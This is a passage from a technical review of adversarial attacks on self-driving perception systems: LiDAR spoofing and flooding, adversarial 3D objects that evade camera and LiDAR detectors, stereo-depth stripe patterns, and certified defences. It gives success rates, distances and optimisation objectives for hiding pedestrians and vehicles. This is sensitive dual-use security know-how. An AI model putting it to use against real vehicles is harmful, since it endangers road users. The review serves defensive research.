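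Fingerprinting lets through only about 100 points, which is often enough to fake a car but rarely enough to hide one. Sato and colleagues simulated a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary vehicle and began removing points at various distances. When the attack began at 18 metres or more, the car crashed in all ten trials with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios. It never crashed with the XT32.

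A more complicated code would be harder for an attacker to match, but eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. Splitting that power among N pulses reduces the sensor's range by a factor of roughly √N, so using four pulses instead of one would halve the range, while random timing would not reduce it.

### Tests at 60 km/h

Until 2025, the fastest physical test against a car passing a fixed attacker was at 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a roadside device that automatically tracked the LiDAR on an approaching car. On a private road, the device attacked from up to 110 metres away while a person drove the car at up to 60 km/h. A pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane.

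When a car with a Horizon LiDAR was travelling at 60 km/h, flooding removed at least 97 per cent of the pedestrian's points at distances of 20 to 70 metres, and the detector missed the pedestrian in at least 96 per cent of cases. Without an attack, the detector always found the pedestrian between 10 and 40 metres, so the attack caused the failure at those distances. At 60 km/h the car needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting the driver's or the software's reaction time.

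The researchers also made fingerprinting less effective by concentrating the pulses when the LiDAR scans the target. In a static test, the share of XT32 points removed from a region 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high rose to 96 per cent. The attack hid a parked car from Apollo's detector 98 per cent of the time over 15 seconds. XT32's perfect record in the earlier crash simulation therefore no longer shows that fingerprinting is enough protection.

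The road test of this method is less convincing. At 60 km/h against the AT128, another LiDAR with fingerprinting, the attack reportedly succeeded every time beyond 40 metres but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. The detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at that shorter distance even without an attack, so the test shows no clear effect near the braking distance.

Adding points was also harder on the road than in the laboratory. The device projected a false wall in front of a car with a VLP-32c, which has no random timing. At 60 km/h, it added an average of 1,016 points when the wall was 20 to 30 metres away, and between 248 and 897 at other distances. In the static test, the same LiDAR model had recorded 9,711 false points.

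In the final tests, Autoware controlled a small vehicle with the same kind of LiDAR. The vehicle stopped in front of the false wall at 15 km/h. At 5 km/h, it hit an inflatable car whose points the attack had removed; without the attack, it had stopped 7 metres short of the car. These physical tests covered the whole chain from laser to steering and brakes, but at low speed and with software that detected obstacles from LiDAR alone. A human drove in the 60 km/h tests, so no one has yet shown a laser causing a self-driving car to crash at that speed. The results also don't cover Waymo's own LiDARs, which the researchers couldn't buy.

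### From points to pixels

At 80 points per degree, a full VLP-16 scan has about 28,800 points, and a VLP-32c scan has about twice as many, or 57,600. The table compares the number of false or removed points with these totals and with the 465,750 pixels of a KITTI depth image, counting one pixel per point.

| Study | LiDAR and setting | Points affected | Share of a full scan | Share of depth pixels |
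| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cao and colleagues, 2019 | VLP-16, indoors | 60 added | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2020 | VLP-16, up to 5 m | 200 added | 0.7% | 0.04% |
| Jin and colleagues, 2023 | One of two models, up to 15 m | 4,200 | – | 0.9% |
| Cao and colleagues, 2022 | VLP-16, indoors at 2.5 m | 3,600 removed | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Sato and colleagues, 2023 | VLP-16, outdoors at 10 m | 6,514 added | 23% | 1.4% |
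| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | VLP-32c on a car at 60 km/h | 1,016 added | 1.8% | 0.2% |

These shares look small because most pixels in a raw depth image are empty. The VLP-16's measurements are about 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 2 degrees apart vertically. With a focal length of 700 pixels, they are about 2.4 columns and 24 rows apart near the centre of the image. Suppose an attacker moves 20 neighbouring points in each of 10 lines, or 200 points, from 30 metres to 6. Once software fills the gaps, the block looks like an object 0.4 metres wide and 2.1 metres tall, about the size of a standing person.

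1. The 200 false points land in 200 different pixels.
2. If the LiDAR sits 0.3 metres above the camera, the true points would have appeared 28 rows lower. Those 200 pixels are now empty, which brings the total to 400, or 0.09 per cent of the image.
3. Once the software fills the gaps, the false object covers about 49 columns and 247 rows. That is roughly 12,000 pixels, or 2.6 per cent of the image.

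Each false point therefore accounts for two pixels before filling and about 60 afterwards, so 200 points would account for about 12,000 after filling. KITTI's LiDAR is denser, with one return for every 25 pixels, so 200 points there would account for about 5,000. Both totals are far above the budget of 40 depth pixels in the earlier (10, 40) example. Even the 60 reliable points from 2019 exceed that budget before filling.

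A KITTI image spans about 83 degrees horizontally, and the 6,523 points in the largest attack covered 82.7 degrees. By the same conversion, if the attacker stood straight ahead, the false points would take up only 1.4 per cent of the pixels in the raw image but could determine nearly the whole image after filling. The attack on the moving car covered 10.4 degrees, or about 127 of the 1,242 columns. Removing 8 degrees to hide a pedestrian affects 98 columns, and removing 24 degrees to hide a vehicle affects 298.

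Unlike a sticker, a block of false points covers the same number of pixels at any apparent distance, because the beams have fixed directions. At 60 metres, the block in the example would still fill about 12,000 pixels, but it would look like an object 4 metres wide and 21 metres tall.

### What a laser cannot set

Under the pixel-count model, the attacker can set any depth pixel to any value. A laser attacker has less freedom because the direction of each beam is fixed. As *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* points out, false points have to lie on specific LiDAR rays, so the attacker cannot change pixels between the scan lines until the filling step. In the usual mode, the sensor also records only one distance per beam, so a false surface at 6 metres replaces whatever the beam would have shown behind it.

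Sato and colleagues express the remaining uncertainty in a formula. If the attacker aims for a point at position x, measured from the sensor, the LiDAR records

$$x' = x + (\delta_{\text{timing}} + \delta_{\text{point}} + \delta_{\text{scan}})\,\frac{x}{\|x\|},$$

where the fraction is the direction of the beam. Every error moves the point nearer or farther along that line and never sideways. On the VLP-16, δ_point has a typical size of 10 centimetres and differs from point to point, while δ_scan is about 35 centimetres and shifts the whole pattern together. The term δ_timing is zero for a sensor with fixed timing. On Helios it is typically 1.5 metres, which is enough to pull a flat car rear apart.

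The attack angle further limits which pixels an attacker can change. False light has to enter the receiver from roughly the direction in which the sensor is pointing, so the affected points form one sector around the attacker and can't be scattered across the image like SegPAR's changes. The false light must also arrive while the sensor is accepting returns. For the VLP-16 this window is about 667 nanoseconds, which limits the false distance to about 100 metres.

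To cover the larger attacks, r₂ would have to be in the thousands, even though the changed pixels form a compact region and the attacker has limited control over their values. A model that bounds the angle of the affected sector would describe these attacks more closely than one that counts scattered pixels.

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) argues that spoofing is hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it requires precise aiming, tight timing and constant contact with the sensor. The tests at 60 km/h weaken the point about aiming, at least on a straight, flat road where the attacker knows the LiDAR's height. The paper itself studies malware inside a LiDAR. Malware that can rewrite the sensor's output doesn't need to aim, and it is much closer to the attacker in the pixel-count model.

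### Detecting an attack in the data

Software can look for traces that a laser leaves in the scan. Cao and colleagues proposed two checks against their removal attack. The first looks for false shadows. It caught 91.2 per cent of attacks but raised a false alarm on 17.5 per cent of normal scans, which is nearly two false alarms a second at ten scans a second. The second uses the horizontal angles of the points. It caught every attack in their data and raised a false alarm on only 0.02 per cent of normal scans, or about once every eight minutes.

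Flooding leaves a different trace, a sector full of random distances. Sato and colleagues expect this to be easy to recognise and recommend slowing down when it appears. However, recognising the attack doesn't restore the missing pedestrian to the point cloud. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the randomised points hold no usable information about the original scene. It therefore tries to rebuild the scene from the full waveform, the light signal the sensor receives over time before reducing it to a single distance.

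False points can also mislead a car about its own position, since many vehicles locate themselves by matching successive scans. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made such an attack work in cities and indoors, where earlier attempts had often failed because there were many real landmarks. Its defence compares the position estimated from the scans with readings from motion sensors inside the vehicle, which a laser can't reach. These sensors reveal a false change of position but can't reveal a missing pedestrian.

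### Interference with the whole sensor

Some attacks on LiDAR don't need a laser. Security Boulevard's *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) presents research that used electromagnetic interference to disturb the receiving circuit, internal monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts. A fault in the steering could affect every point in a scan. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to disrupt obstacle detection in Autoware without transmitting anything.

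The Perspective-Shift attack, from a 2026 paper at the USENIX VehicleSec symposium, uses tape over a sensor. On a round LiDAR housing with a radius of 5 centimetres, a strip of tape 2 centimetres wide would cover about 23 degrees. That is about 1,800 points of a VLP-16 scan and, if the strip faces forward, 284 columns of a KITTI image. The strip stays in place between scans, so the attacker doesn't need to aim or time anything. A budget that includes this attack would have to allow changes to more than 100,000 pixels of the filled depth image.

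## One object or pattern that changes both the colour and the depth data

An attacker could change both the colour and the depth data by putting a sticker in the camera's view and firing a laser at the LiDAR. Khan and colleagues, who simulated a false pedestrian made in a similar way, estimate that the two effects must occur within 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. The attacker also needs a rough idea of how the car aligns its sensors. A single physical object avoids both problems because the light that reaches the camera and the laser pulses that return to the LiDAR come from the same place at the same time.

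### A traffic cone that neither sensor detects

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed objects that a camera network and a LiDAR network both miss. They started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, whose surface is made of small triangles, and moved the corners of the triangles. The new shape reflects laser beams from slightly different points and changes the outline and shading in the camera image. They did not change the colours, because strange colours look suspicious and are hard to print accurately.

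The search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L_{\text{detect}}(t(S'))\big] + \lambda L_{\text{smooth}}(S'),$$

where S′ is the changed shape and the first term is an average over random small rotations and shifts t. L_detect is the sum of the confidence scores that the two networks give the object, and L_smooth penalises rough surfaces, which are hard to print. No corner may move more than 2 centimetres in any of the three directions.

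The attack targeted networks from Apollo and Autoware, which use late fusion with fixed rules. If both the camera and depth networks miss the object, no fusion rule can recover it. The attack therefore works even if the car brakes whenever either network detects an obstacle, the rule that made hiding an object harder in the late fusion example.

A gradient search requires scores that change smoothly with small changes in the object's shape, but the LiDAR networks' scores don't. These networks first divide space into cells and compute features such as the number of points in each cell. A point that moves slightly usually stays in its cell, so the count doesn't change and the gradient is zero. Cao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing test of whether a point is in a cell with a steep curve that has a usable gradient. In their example, ordinary interpolation gives a point a value of 0.504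 for the cell that contains it, while the steep curve gives the correct value of 1.0.

The researchers rendered each of three objects, a 1-metre-tall cone, a bench and a child's toy car, into 100 KITTI scenes. They placed the objects 7 metres ahead of the car, about the braking distance at 40 km/h. The ordinary versions were always detected. Both networks missed the altered cone and bench in every scene, and the altered toy car in 91 to 97 per cent of scenes, depending on the pair of networks. When no corner could move more than half a centimetre, both networks still missed the cone in 76 per cent of scenes. Random dents of about the same average size as the original 2-centimetre changes succeeded in only 8 per cent of scenes, so the choice of dents matters much more than their size.

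The physical tests were less complete. For a full-size test, the researchers printed a 75-centimetre cube and drove a LiDAR-equipped car around it. The LiDAR network detected an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames and the altered one in 1 of 108. They tested both sensors together only in miniature, with a small printed cone, a phone camera and a VLP-16 LiDAR. The system detected the ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions, and both networks missed the altered cone at 18 of 20.

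In a driving simulator, Apollo drove towards the cone at 30 km/h. It hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary one every time. Neither network had detected the altered cone in any frame.

The best simple defence, a median filter on the inputs, lowered the attack's success rate to 66 per cent, and the system still detected every ordinary cone. This probably overstates the filter's effectiveness, because the attacker did not adapt the cone to it. The attack requires white-box access, and the researchers did not test it on networks that merge camera and LiDAR features internally.

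### Changing shape and colour together

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked a network of that kind called MMF, which projects camera features into 3D space and merges them with LiDAR features. They put an object on the roof of another car so that the network would miss the car. They required one object to work on every car in the dataset, whereas Cao and colleagues ran a separate search for each scene.

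The search starts from a sphere made of 320 triangles, each divided into a 5 × 5 grid of colours, and repeats four steps:

1. Place the object on a car's roof in a recorded scene.
2. Trace the LiDAR's beams to the object and add the resulting points to the scan.
3. Draw the object in the camera image, with sunlight and with nearer things in front of it.
4. Run the detector, then adjust the shape and colours to make the result worse.

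Write C for the camera image, P for the point cloud, v for the position of a corner and a for a colour value. The attacker's loss L then changes according to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial C}\frac{\partial C}{\partial v} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial P}\frac{\partial P}{\partial v}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial C}\frac{\partial C}{\partial a}.$$

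Moving a triangle's corner changes both the camera image and the LiDAR data, so its gradient has two terms, and the search has to balance them when they conflict. Recolouring a triangle changes only the camera image, so the search can use colour to mislead the camera without changing a shape that misleads the LiDAR.

To hide the car, the loss includes the term

$$-\sum_b \text{IoU}(b, b^*)\,\log(1 - s_b),$$

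where b* is the car's true box and s_b is the confidence of a predicted box b. A box that overlaps the car by 0.9 with a confidence of 0.95 adds 2.7 to the loss. Lowering its confidence to 0.5 reduces that to 0.6, so the search concentrates on confident, well-placed boxes. Other terms reward false cars elsewhere and penalise rough surfaces.

The table shows the share of previously detected cars that the attack hid. There were 12,284 cars from KITTI and 77,818 from Xenith, a dataset recorded in North American cities. When Tu and colleagues attacked only one sensor's data, they blocked the gradient from the other sensor but still rendered the object for both.

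| Detector | Data the search attacked | Cars hidden, KITTI | Cars hidden, Xenith |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera and LiDAR | None (random object) | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Camera | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Both | 32.8% | 43.2% |
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 31.9% | 23.8% |

Adding a camera protected the detector from an object optimised against LiDAR alone, but not from one optimised against both sensors. On Xenith, the object optimised against both hid nearly twice as many cars from the camera-LiDAR detector as the LiDAR attack hid from the LiDAR-only detector. Tu and colleagues attribute this to fragile camera features. The attack's design may also contribute, because the search could adjust 24,000 colour values but only 486 corner coordinates.

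These rates may overstate how many cars the detector missed. A car counted as hidden if no predicted box overlapped it with an IoU above 0.7, and a box 1.8 metres wide falls below that threshold when it is 32 centimetres too far to one side. The tests used rendered objects in recorded scenes and did not include a printed version.

The roof object sometimes caused the network to detect false cars far behind it. A LiDAR point from a distant surface can land next to the object in the camera image, and the network then attaches the object's camera features to that point. The LiDAR scans continuously while the camera captures its image in an instant, and the small timing differences that result make this error more likely.

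Training on attacked scenes, combined with smoothing the camera features, cut the share of hidden cars on Xenith from 43.2 to 3.6 per cent. Average precision on clean data fell by less than one point. The share of attacks that produced a false car fell much less, from 11.8 to 7.5 per cent, because retraining does not correct the faulty link between pixels and distant points.

### A pedestrian-like figure built from text prompts

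*Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack that works without access to the inside of the networks. The attack generates a 3D figure that resembles a pedestrian and searches for versions that detectors miss. A language model edits two text prompts, one for shape ("with a bag in hand") and one for appearance. Image generators turn the prompts into four matching views, and another program builds a 3D figure from them. The software then inserts the figure into the camera image and LiDAR scan.

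For each detector, the search penalises

$$\max(s - \theta, 0),$$

where s is the detector's confidence in the figure and θ is the threshold for reporting an object. Once the score falls below the threshold, lowering it further brings no benefit, so the search can concentrate on the other detector. It also penalises figures that look unlike real pedestrians or that work from only some angles.

Li and colleagues inserted the figures into 50 nuScenes frames, 5 to 15 metres ahead of the car and at four angles. They used 800 detector queries per frame. The detectors were YOLOv10x, which uses a camera image, and MambaFusion, which uses cameras and LiDAR.

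| Figure | Missed by camera detector | Missed by fusion detector | Missed by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary generated pedestrian | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Optimised against the camera detector | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| Optimised against the fusion detector | 15% | 87% | 14% |
| Optimised against both | 68% | 96% | 64% |

Fooling one detector did little to fool the other, so an attacker has to target both. In the last row, one detector missed 68 per cent of the figures and the other missed 96 per cent, so at least 64 per cent must have been missed by both. The measured rate was exactly 64 per cent, which means at least one detector missed the figure in every trial. The result for a car therefore depends heavily on how it combines the detectors. A car that brakes only when both report the figure would have missed it every time, while one that brakes when either reports it would have missed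 it 64 per cent of the time.

The 96 per cent may include cases in which the fusion detector found the figure but misplaced its box, because a detection counted only if its 3D box overlapped the figure with an IoU above 0.5. For a figure 60 centimetres wide, a sideways error of 20 centimetres is enough to fail. This strict test may also explain why the fusion detector missed a fifth of the ordinary generated pedestrians.

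The language model contributed less than the search. Random edits reached a joint success rate of 13.9 per cent, while a simple search that always picked the best-scoring edit reached 61.2 per cent, close to the full method's 64 per cent. Without another search, the edited figures also escaped both detectors in 66 per cent of cases when BEVFusion replaced MambaFusion, and in 59 per cent on KITTI scenes.

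Li and colleagues also tested the attack of Cao and colleagues. They report that both detectors missed the object in 20.9 per cent of cases, but that the camera detector missed it in only 18.6 per cent. Whenever both detectors miss the object, the camera detector has missed it, so at least one of these percentages is wrong, and the comparison can't show how well the older attack works on newer detectors. Nobody has built one of the generated figures and tested it with real sensors.

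### Stripes that give stereo cameras the wrong depth

In a car that computes depth from two cameras, a flat pattern can change both kinds of data. The software compares a pixel in column x of the left image with pixels in column x − d of the right image and chooses the disparity d with the lowest matching cost C(x, d). If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then, in the notation of *DepthVanish* (2025), a paper on patches that mislead stereo cameras,

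$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns)$$

for any whole number n. A stripe in the left image matches its neighbours in the right image almost as well as it matches itself.

The width of the stripes determines the size of the error. Suppose the pattern is on a flat surface facing the cameras and repeats every p metres, and b is the distance between the cameras. A match that is n repeats off changes the distance from z to

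$$z' = z \cdot \frac{b}{b + np}.$$

If b is 0.5 metres and the stripes repeat every 10 centimetres, a matching error of one repeat makes a surface at 10 metres appear to be at 12.5 or 8.3 metres. The ratio of apparent to true distance stays the same as the car approaches, because the disparity and the spacing of the stripes in the image grow in proportion.

The software can choose the wrong match because of pixel sampling and camera calibration, according to *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026). To see how sampling can do this, suppose the true disparity is 35.5 pixels, the stripes repeat every 7.5 pixels, and the software compares only whole-pixel shifts. Shifts of 35 and 36 are both half a pixel off, but shifts of 28 and 43 match the stripes exactly. With the same cameras and a focal length of 700 pixels, the surface is 9.9 metres away, but the best matches put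 it at 12.5 or 8.1 metres. Small calibration errors can also change which match the software chooses.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues used simple repeating patterns to control the apparent depth of real obstacles. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They also tested another stereo camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo with LiDAR. Although LiDAR is an obvious check on stereo depth, fusing the two doesn't automatically remove the problem.

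*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was. In a real driving test, half a second of exposure to the pattern triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. In CARLA simulations, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h, a speed at which a car covers 5.6 metres in half a second. The false depth comes from a matching error that a printed pattern would also rely on, and that fences and other regular structures can cause without an attacker.

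Some repeating patches barely change the estimated depth. In an example from *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7 metres away and its estimated depth was 7.1 metres. The spacing of the pattern may partly explain why such patches fail, but stereo networks also use a patch's surroundings, which can help them find the right match.

Existing defences failed against the stripes. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose using the similarity scores of candidate matches to detect and suppress false depths. Several almost equally good matches indicate that the pattern is ambiguous, even if the software can't tell which match is correct.

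### Linked changes and separate pixel budgets

All these attacks change thousands of pixels in one connected region, at matching positions in both images. The table gives estimated pixel counts for KITTI's focal length of about 700 pixels. Each estimate covers the whole rectangle around the object, so the true counts are somewhat lower, and about half as large for the cone. The sizes of the figure and the striped pattern are assumptions.

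| Object | Size and distance | Pixels in each image | LiDAR returns before filling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered traffic cone | 0.5 × 1 m at 7 m | 5,000 | 200 |
| Object on a car roof | 1.6 × 1 m at 10 m | 7,800 | 310 |
| Pedestrian-like figure | 0.6 × 1.7 m at 10 m | 5,000 | 200 |
| Striped pattern | 0.5 × 0.5 m at 10 m | 1,200 | None (stereo depth) |

Even the raw LiDAR counts exceed the 40 depth pixels in the earlier (10, 40) example. In a filled depth image, the cone would require a budget of several thousand pixels for each sensor.

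A pair of budgets that large would cover the cone, but it would also allow many changes that no cone can make. A rectangle of 50 × 100 pixels has about 329,000 possible positions in a KITTI image. If an attacker could place one rectangle in the colour image and another in the depth image independently, there would be about 108 billion combinations. A physical object has only about 329,000, because its position in one image fixes its position in the other. The budgets would also allow changes to pixels scattered across each image.

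The pixel values differ just as much. The altered cone's surface moves by a few centimetres, and its outline by up to about two pixels in each direction. Nearly all its depth pixels still count as changed, because the depth files record distance in millimetres. Under the pixel-count model, an attacker allowed to change the same number of pixels could set each of them to any distance up to 65 metres.

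An attack of this size can make a guarantee impossible for any detector. A pedestrian 10 metres away fits inside 5,000 pixels, so an attacker who can change 5,000 pixels in each of the colour and depth images could replace the person with the empty road behind them. The resulting pair of images could be identical to a pair from a street with nobody in it. No network can output different results for identical pairs, so no certificate can cover both scenes.

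Stereo software computes depth from the left and right colour images, so the attacker changes only what the cameras see and the software produces the false depth. A defender could therefore set a budget only for changes to the two colour images and treat the depth calculation as part of the model, as with the filling of LiDAR gaps. If the defender also sets a separate depth budget, they have to allow for the attacker's changes twice, once in the colour image and again in the depth computed from it.

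### Bounding rotation and distance instead

Huang, Chu and colleagues, in *COMMIT*, a paper from 2025, limit how an object moves instead of how many pixels change. They consider a car ahead that may turn by up to 30 degrees either way, or stand anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away. For a camera image x and a point cloud p, the possible inputs are

$$\{(T_x(x, z),\; T_p(p, z)) : z \in \mathcal{Z}\},$$

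where z is the angle or distance and 𝒵 is its allowed range. T_x and T_p produce the image and point cloud for that value of z. Because both depend on the same z, the attacker can't turn the car in one sensor's data and leave it straight in the other's.

The method runs an existing detector many times on copies of the inputs with random noise added and takes the median of the outputs. This averaging makes the result change gradually. Suppose a movement changes the image by at most M_x and the point cloud by at most M_p, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. If the noise levels are σ_x and σ_p, the median confidence after the movement can't be lower than the original noisy runs' quantile

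$$\underline{q} = \Phi(-\rho), \quad \text{with } \rho = \sqrt{(M_x/\sigma_x)^2 + (M_p/\sigma_p)^2},$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if M_x/σ_x is 0.4 and M_p/σ_p is 0.3, ρ is 0.5 and the quantile is 0.31. If 69 per cent of the original noisy runs give a confidence of at least 0.8, the median will still be at least 0.8 after any such movement.

A turn of 30 degrees changes the data too much for one such step, so Huang and colleagues divide the range into 600 intervals of 0.1 degrees. They run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies for each interval and use the worst result. The same calculation gives limits for each number that describes the predicted box, and they use these to derive a lower limit on its IoU.

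They tested 62 simulated scenes for each kind of movement. The table gives the percentage of scenes where confidence is guaranteed to stay at or above 0.8, or the box's IoU at or above 0.5, over the whole range.

| Detector | Sensors | Turn: confidence | Turn: box | Distance: confidence | Distance: box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8 | 0 | 27.4 | 0 |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
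| CLOCs | Both | 50.0 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | Both | 99.7 | 0 | 85.5 | 0 |

The figure of 99.7 per cent for MVX-Net must be an error, because each of the 62 scenes counts for 1.6 per cent and no whole number of scenes gives that share. A direct search also found turns that defeated the smoothed detector in 6.5 per cent of scenes.

Only CLOCs has guarantees for the position of the box over these ranges. It has them in every scene for turns of up to 10 degrees, but in only about half of the scenes at 30 degrees. Fusion doesn't always help. The camera-only detector has more guarantees for confidence than CLOCs under rotation, and more than FocalsConv under changes of distance. How the network combines the sensors seems to matter as much as using both.

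The guarantees hold with only 95 per cent confidence, because the method estimates quantiles from random samples. They also assume that the largest change in the data within each small interval is the one between its two ends, which Huang and colleagues checked by experiment but did not prove. The camera images were only 64 × 87 pixels, about one eightieth of the number in a KITTI image.

COMMIT doesn't protect against the altered cone or the roof object, since neither attack rotates or shifts an ordinary car. Extending the method to them would be difficult. Dividing one angle into 600 intervals is manageable, but the roof object's shape has 486 adjustable coordinates, and splitting the range of each in two would give about 10¹⁴⁶ combinations to check.

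### How few studies attack fusion itself

Khan and colleagues' April 2026 review covers 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025, selected from 124 papers. Seven of the studies attack fusion systems, and only four of those interfere with more than one sensor. Three of the four, including one by Cao and colleagues and one by Tu and colleagues, change camera and LiDAR data together, while the fourth combines LiDAR with satellite positioning. The review also groups the studies by stage of attack. In that grouping, 41 manipulate sensor input and six target fusion, with some studies in more than one group.

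Sixteen papers suggest fusion as a defence, but Khan and colleagues found no evidence in them that the suggested fusion would stop the attack in question. Fusion therefore has a good reputation for security more because it has seldom been tested than because it has done well in tests.

Only 15 of the studies include real-world tests. Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage of fusion attacks partly to the cost of coordinating equipment for several sensors and partly to the difficulty of getting commercial fusion software. Attacks with a single object don't require this coordination, but full-scale tests still require a suitable vehicle. Cao and colleagues lost access to their vehicle after the LiDAR experiment, and tested both sensors on a model road printed on sheets of A4 paper.

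## Guarantees for a single image: randomized ablation

If an attacker changes eight pixels of an image, a network that receives only the other pixels gives the same answer as before. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) uses this fact in a defence that classifies many copies of the image, each with most of its pixels hidden at random, and takes a vote. The defence guarantees one label for one image, such as "seven" for a handwritten digit. MMCert extends it to a colour image and a depth image, with a separate number of kept pixels for each.

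To classify an image of n pixels, the software follows these steps:

1. Choose k pixels at random, with every set of k pixels equally likely.
2. Hide all the others.
3. Run a network, trained on images with most pixels hidden, and record its answer as one vote.
4. Repeat with new random sets, then return the class with the most votes.

A hidden pixel needs a value that no real pixel can have, so Levine and Feizi store each grey value s, between 0 and 1, as the pair (s, 1 − s) and each hidden pixel as (0, 0). Colour pixels take six numbers instead of three. Using black for hidden pixels would be ambiguous, as zeros are in depth images, because the background of a handwritten digit is also black. Replacing hidden pixels with random colours is much worse, because nothing then marks which pixels are real. A rival method from the same year did this, and its guarantees typically covered 4 pixels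 on handwritten digits, compared with 8 for randomized ablation.

### Deriving the certificate

A vote can change only if the k kept pixels include at least one of the r changed ones. There are C(n, k) ways to choose the kept pixels, and C(n − r, k) of them avoid every changed pixel. The share of votes that the attacker can influence is therefore

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

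In the worst case, all of these votes were for the winning class and switch to the same rival. If the winner had a share p of all possible votes on the clean image, it keeps at least p − Δ on the attacked one. It still has a majority if

$$p - \Delta > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This argument only counts sets of pixels, so it does not depend on which pixels the attacker changes or on their new values.

MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, so n = 784. With k = 45 and r = 8, the share of unaffected votes is

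$$\frac{739}{784} \cdot \frac{738}{783} \cdots \frac{732}{777} \approx 0.62.$$

The attacker can influence about 38 per cent of the votes, so the winner needs about 88 per cent of them on the clean image. For nine changed pixels, it needs 91 per cent. With twelve, the attacker can influence 51 per cent, so even a unanimous vote is not enough. At this setting, no image can therefore be certified against more than 11 changed pixels, however good the network is.

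When each vote uses k of an image's n pixels, the limit is about 0.69 × n/k changed pixels. The altered traffic cone in the previous section covered roughly 5,000 pixels of a KITTI image. Guaranteeing a label against that many scattered changes would limit each vote to 64 of the image's 465,750 pixels, or about one in 7,300.

### Choosing how many pixels to keep

Raising k improves the network's guesses, which are often wrong when k is small, but it also means that more votes include a changed pixel. The table shows this trade-off on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The median certificate is the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of all test images are both correctly classified and certified.

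| Dataset | Pixels n | Kept pixels k | Accuracy without attack | Median certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 74.9% | 0 |
| MNIST | 784 | 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| MNIST | 784 | 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| MNIST | 784 | 100 | 98.8% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 25 | 68.4% | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 75 | 78.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 150 | 85.2% | 4 |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 500 | 52.8% | 0 |
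| ImageNet | 50,176 | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 |

Ordinary networks reach about 99 per cent accuracy on MNIST, 93 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 76 per cent on ImageNet, so the defence lowers accuracy only a little on digits and by about 15 points on photographs. Part of the loss on CIFAR-10 occurs because the network memorises its training images. When 75 pixels were kept, it labelled 99.3 per cent of its training images correctly but only 74.1 per cent of its test images, even though it almost never received the same set of pixels twice.

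The ImageNet median of 16 pixels is low mainly because so many images are misclassified. Among the 61 per cent of images certified for the right class, the median is 33 pixels, just below the maximum of 34 that the formula allows for k = 1,000. For half of these images, more than 98 per cent of the votes must have gone to the right class, so a better network would hardly raise their certificates.

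Undefended networks do badly even when so few pixels are changed. The attacks in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, the type of network Levine and Feizi used on ImageNet, to 15 per cent after 20 changes and 2 per cent after 50.

On MNIST, Levine and Feizi also attacked their own defence with a black-box search. The median attack changed 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defence. The smallest successful attack on a typical image therefore lies between the certified 8 pixels and the 31 found by the search. The certificate is conservative because it counts every influenced vote as going to the same rival class.

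### What a sample of votes can prove

The derivation uses the share of all possible votes, but there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to keep 45 of 784 pixels. Levine and Feizi therefore draw 1,000 random votes to identify the likely winner, then 10,000 new ones to estimate its share. They use new votes because luck may have inflated the winner's share of the first sample.

They use the second sample to calculate a lower limit on p, which replaces p in the certificate. This limit exceeds the true share in at most 5 per cent of samples. Certifying eight pixels on MNIST requires a lower limit of 87.8 per cent. The winner would need 94 of 100 votes to reach that limit, but only about 88.4 per cent of 10,000 votes.

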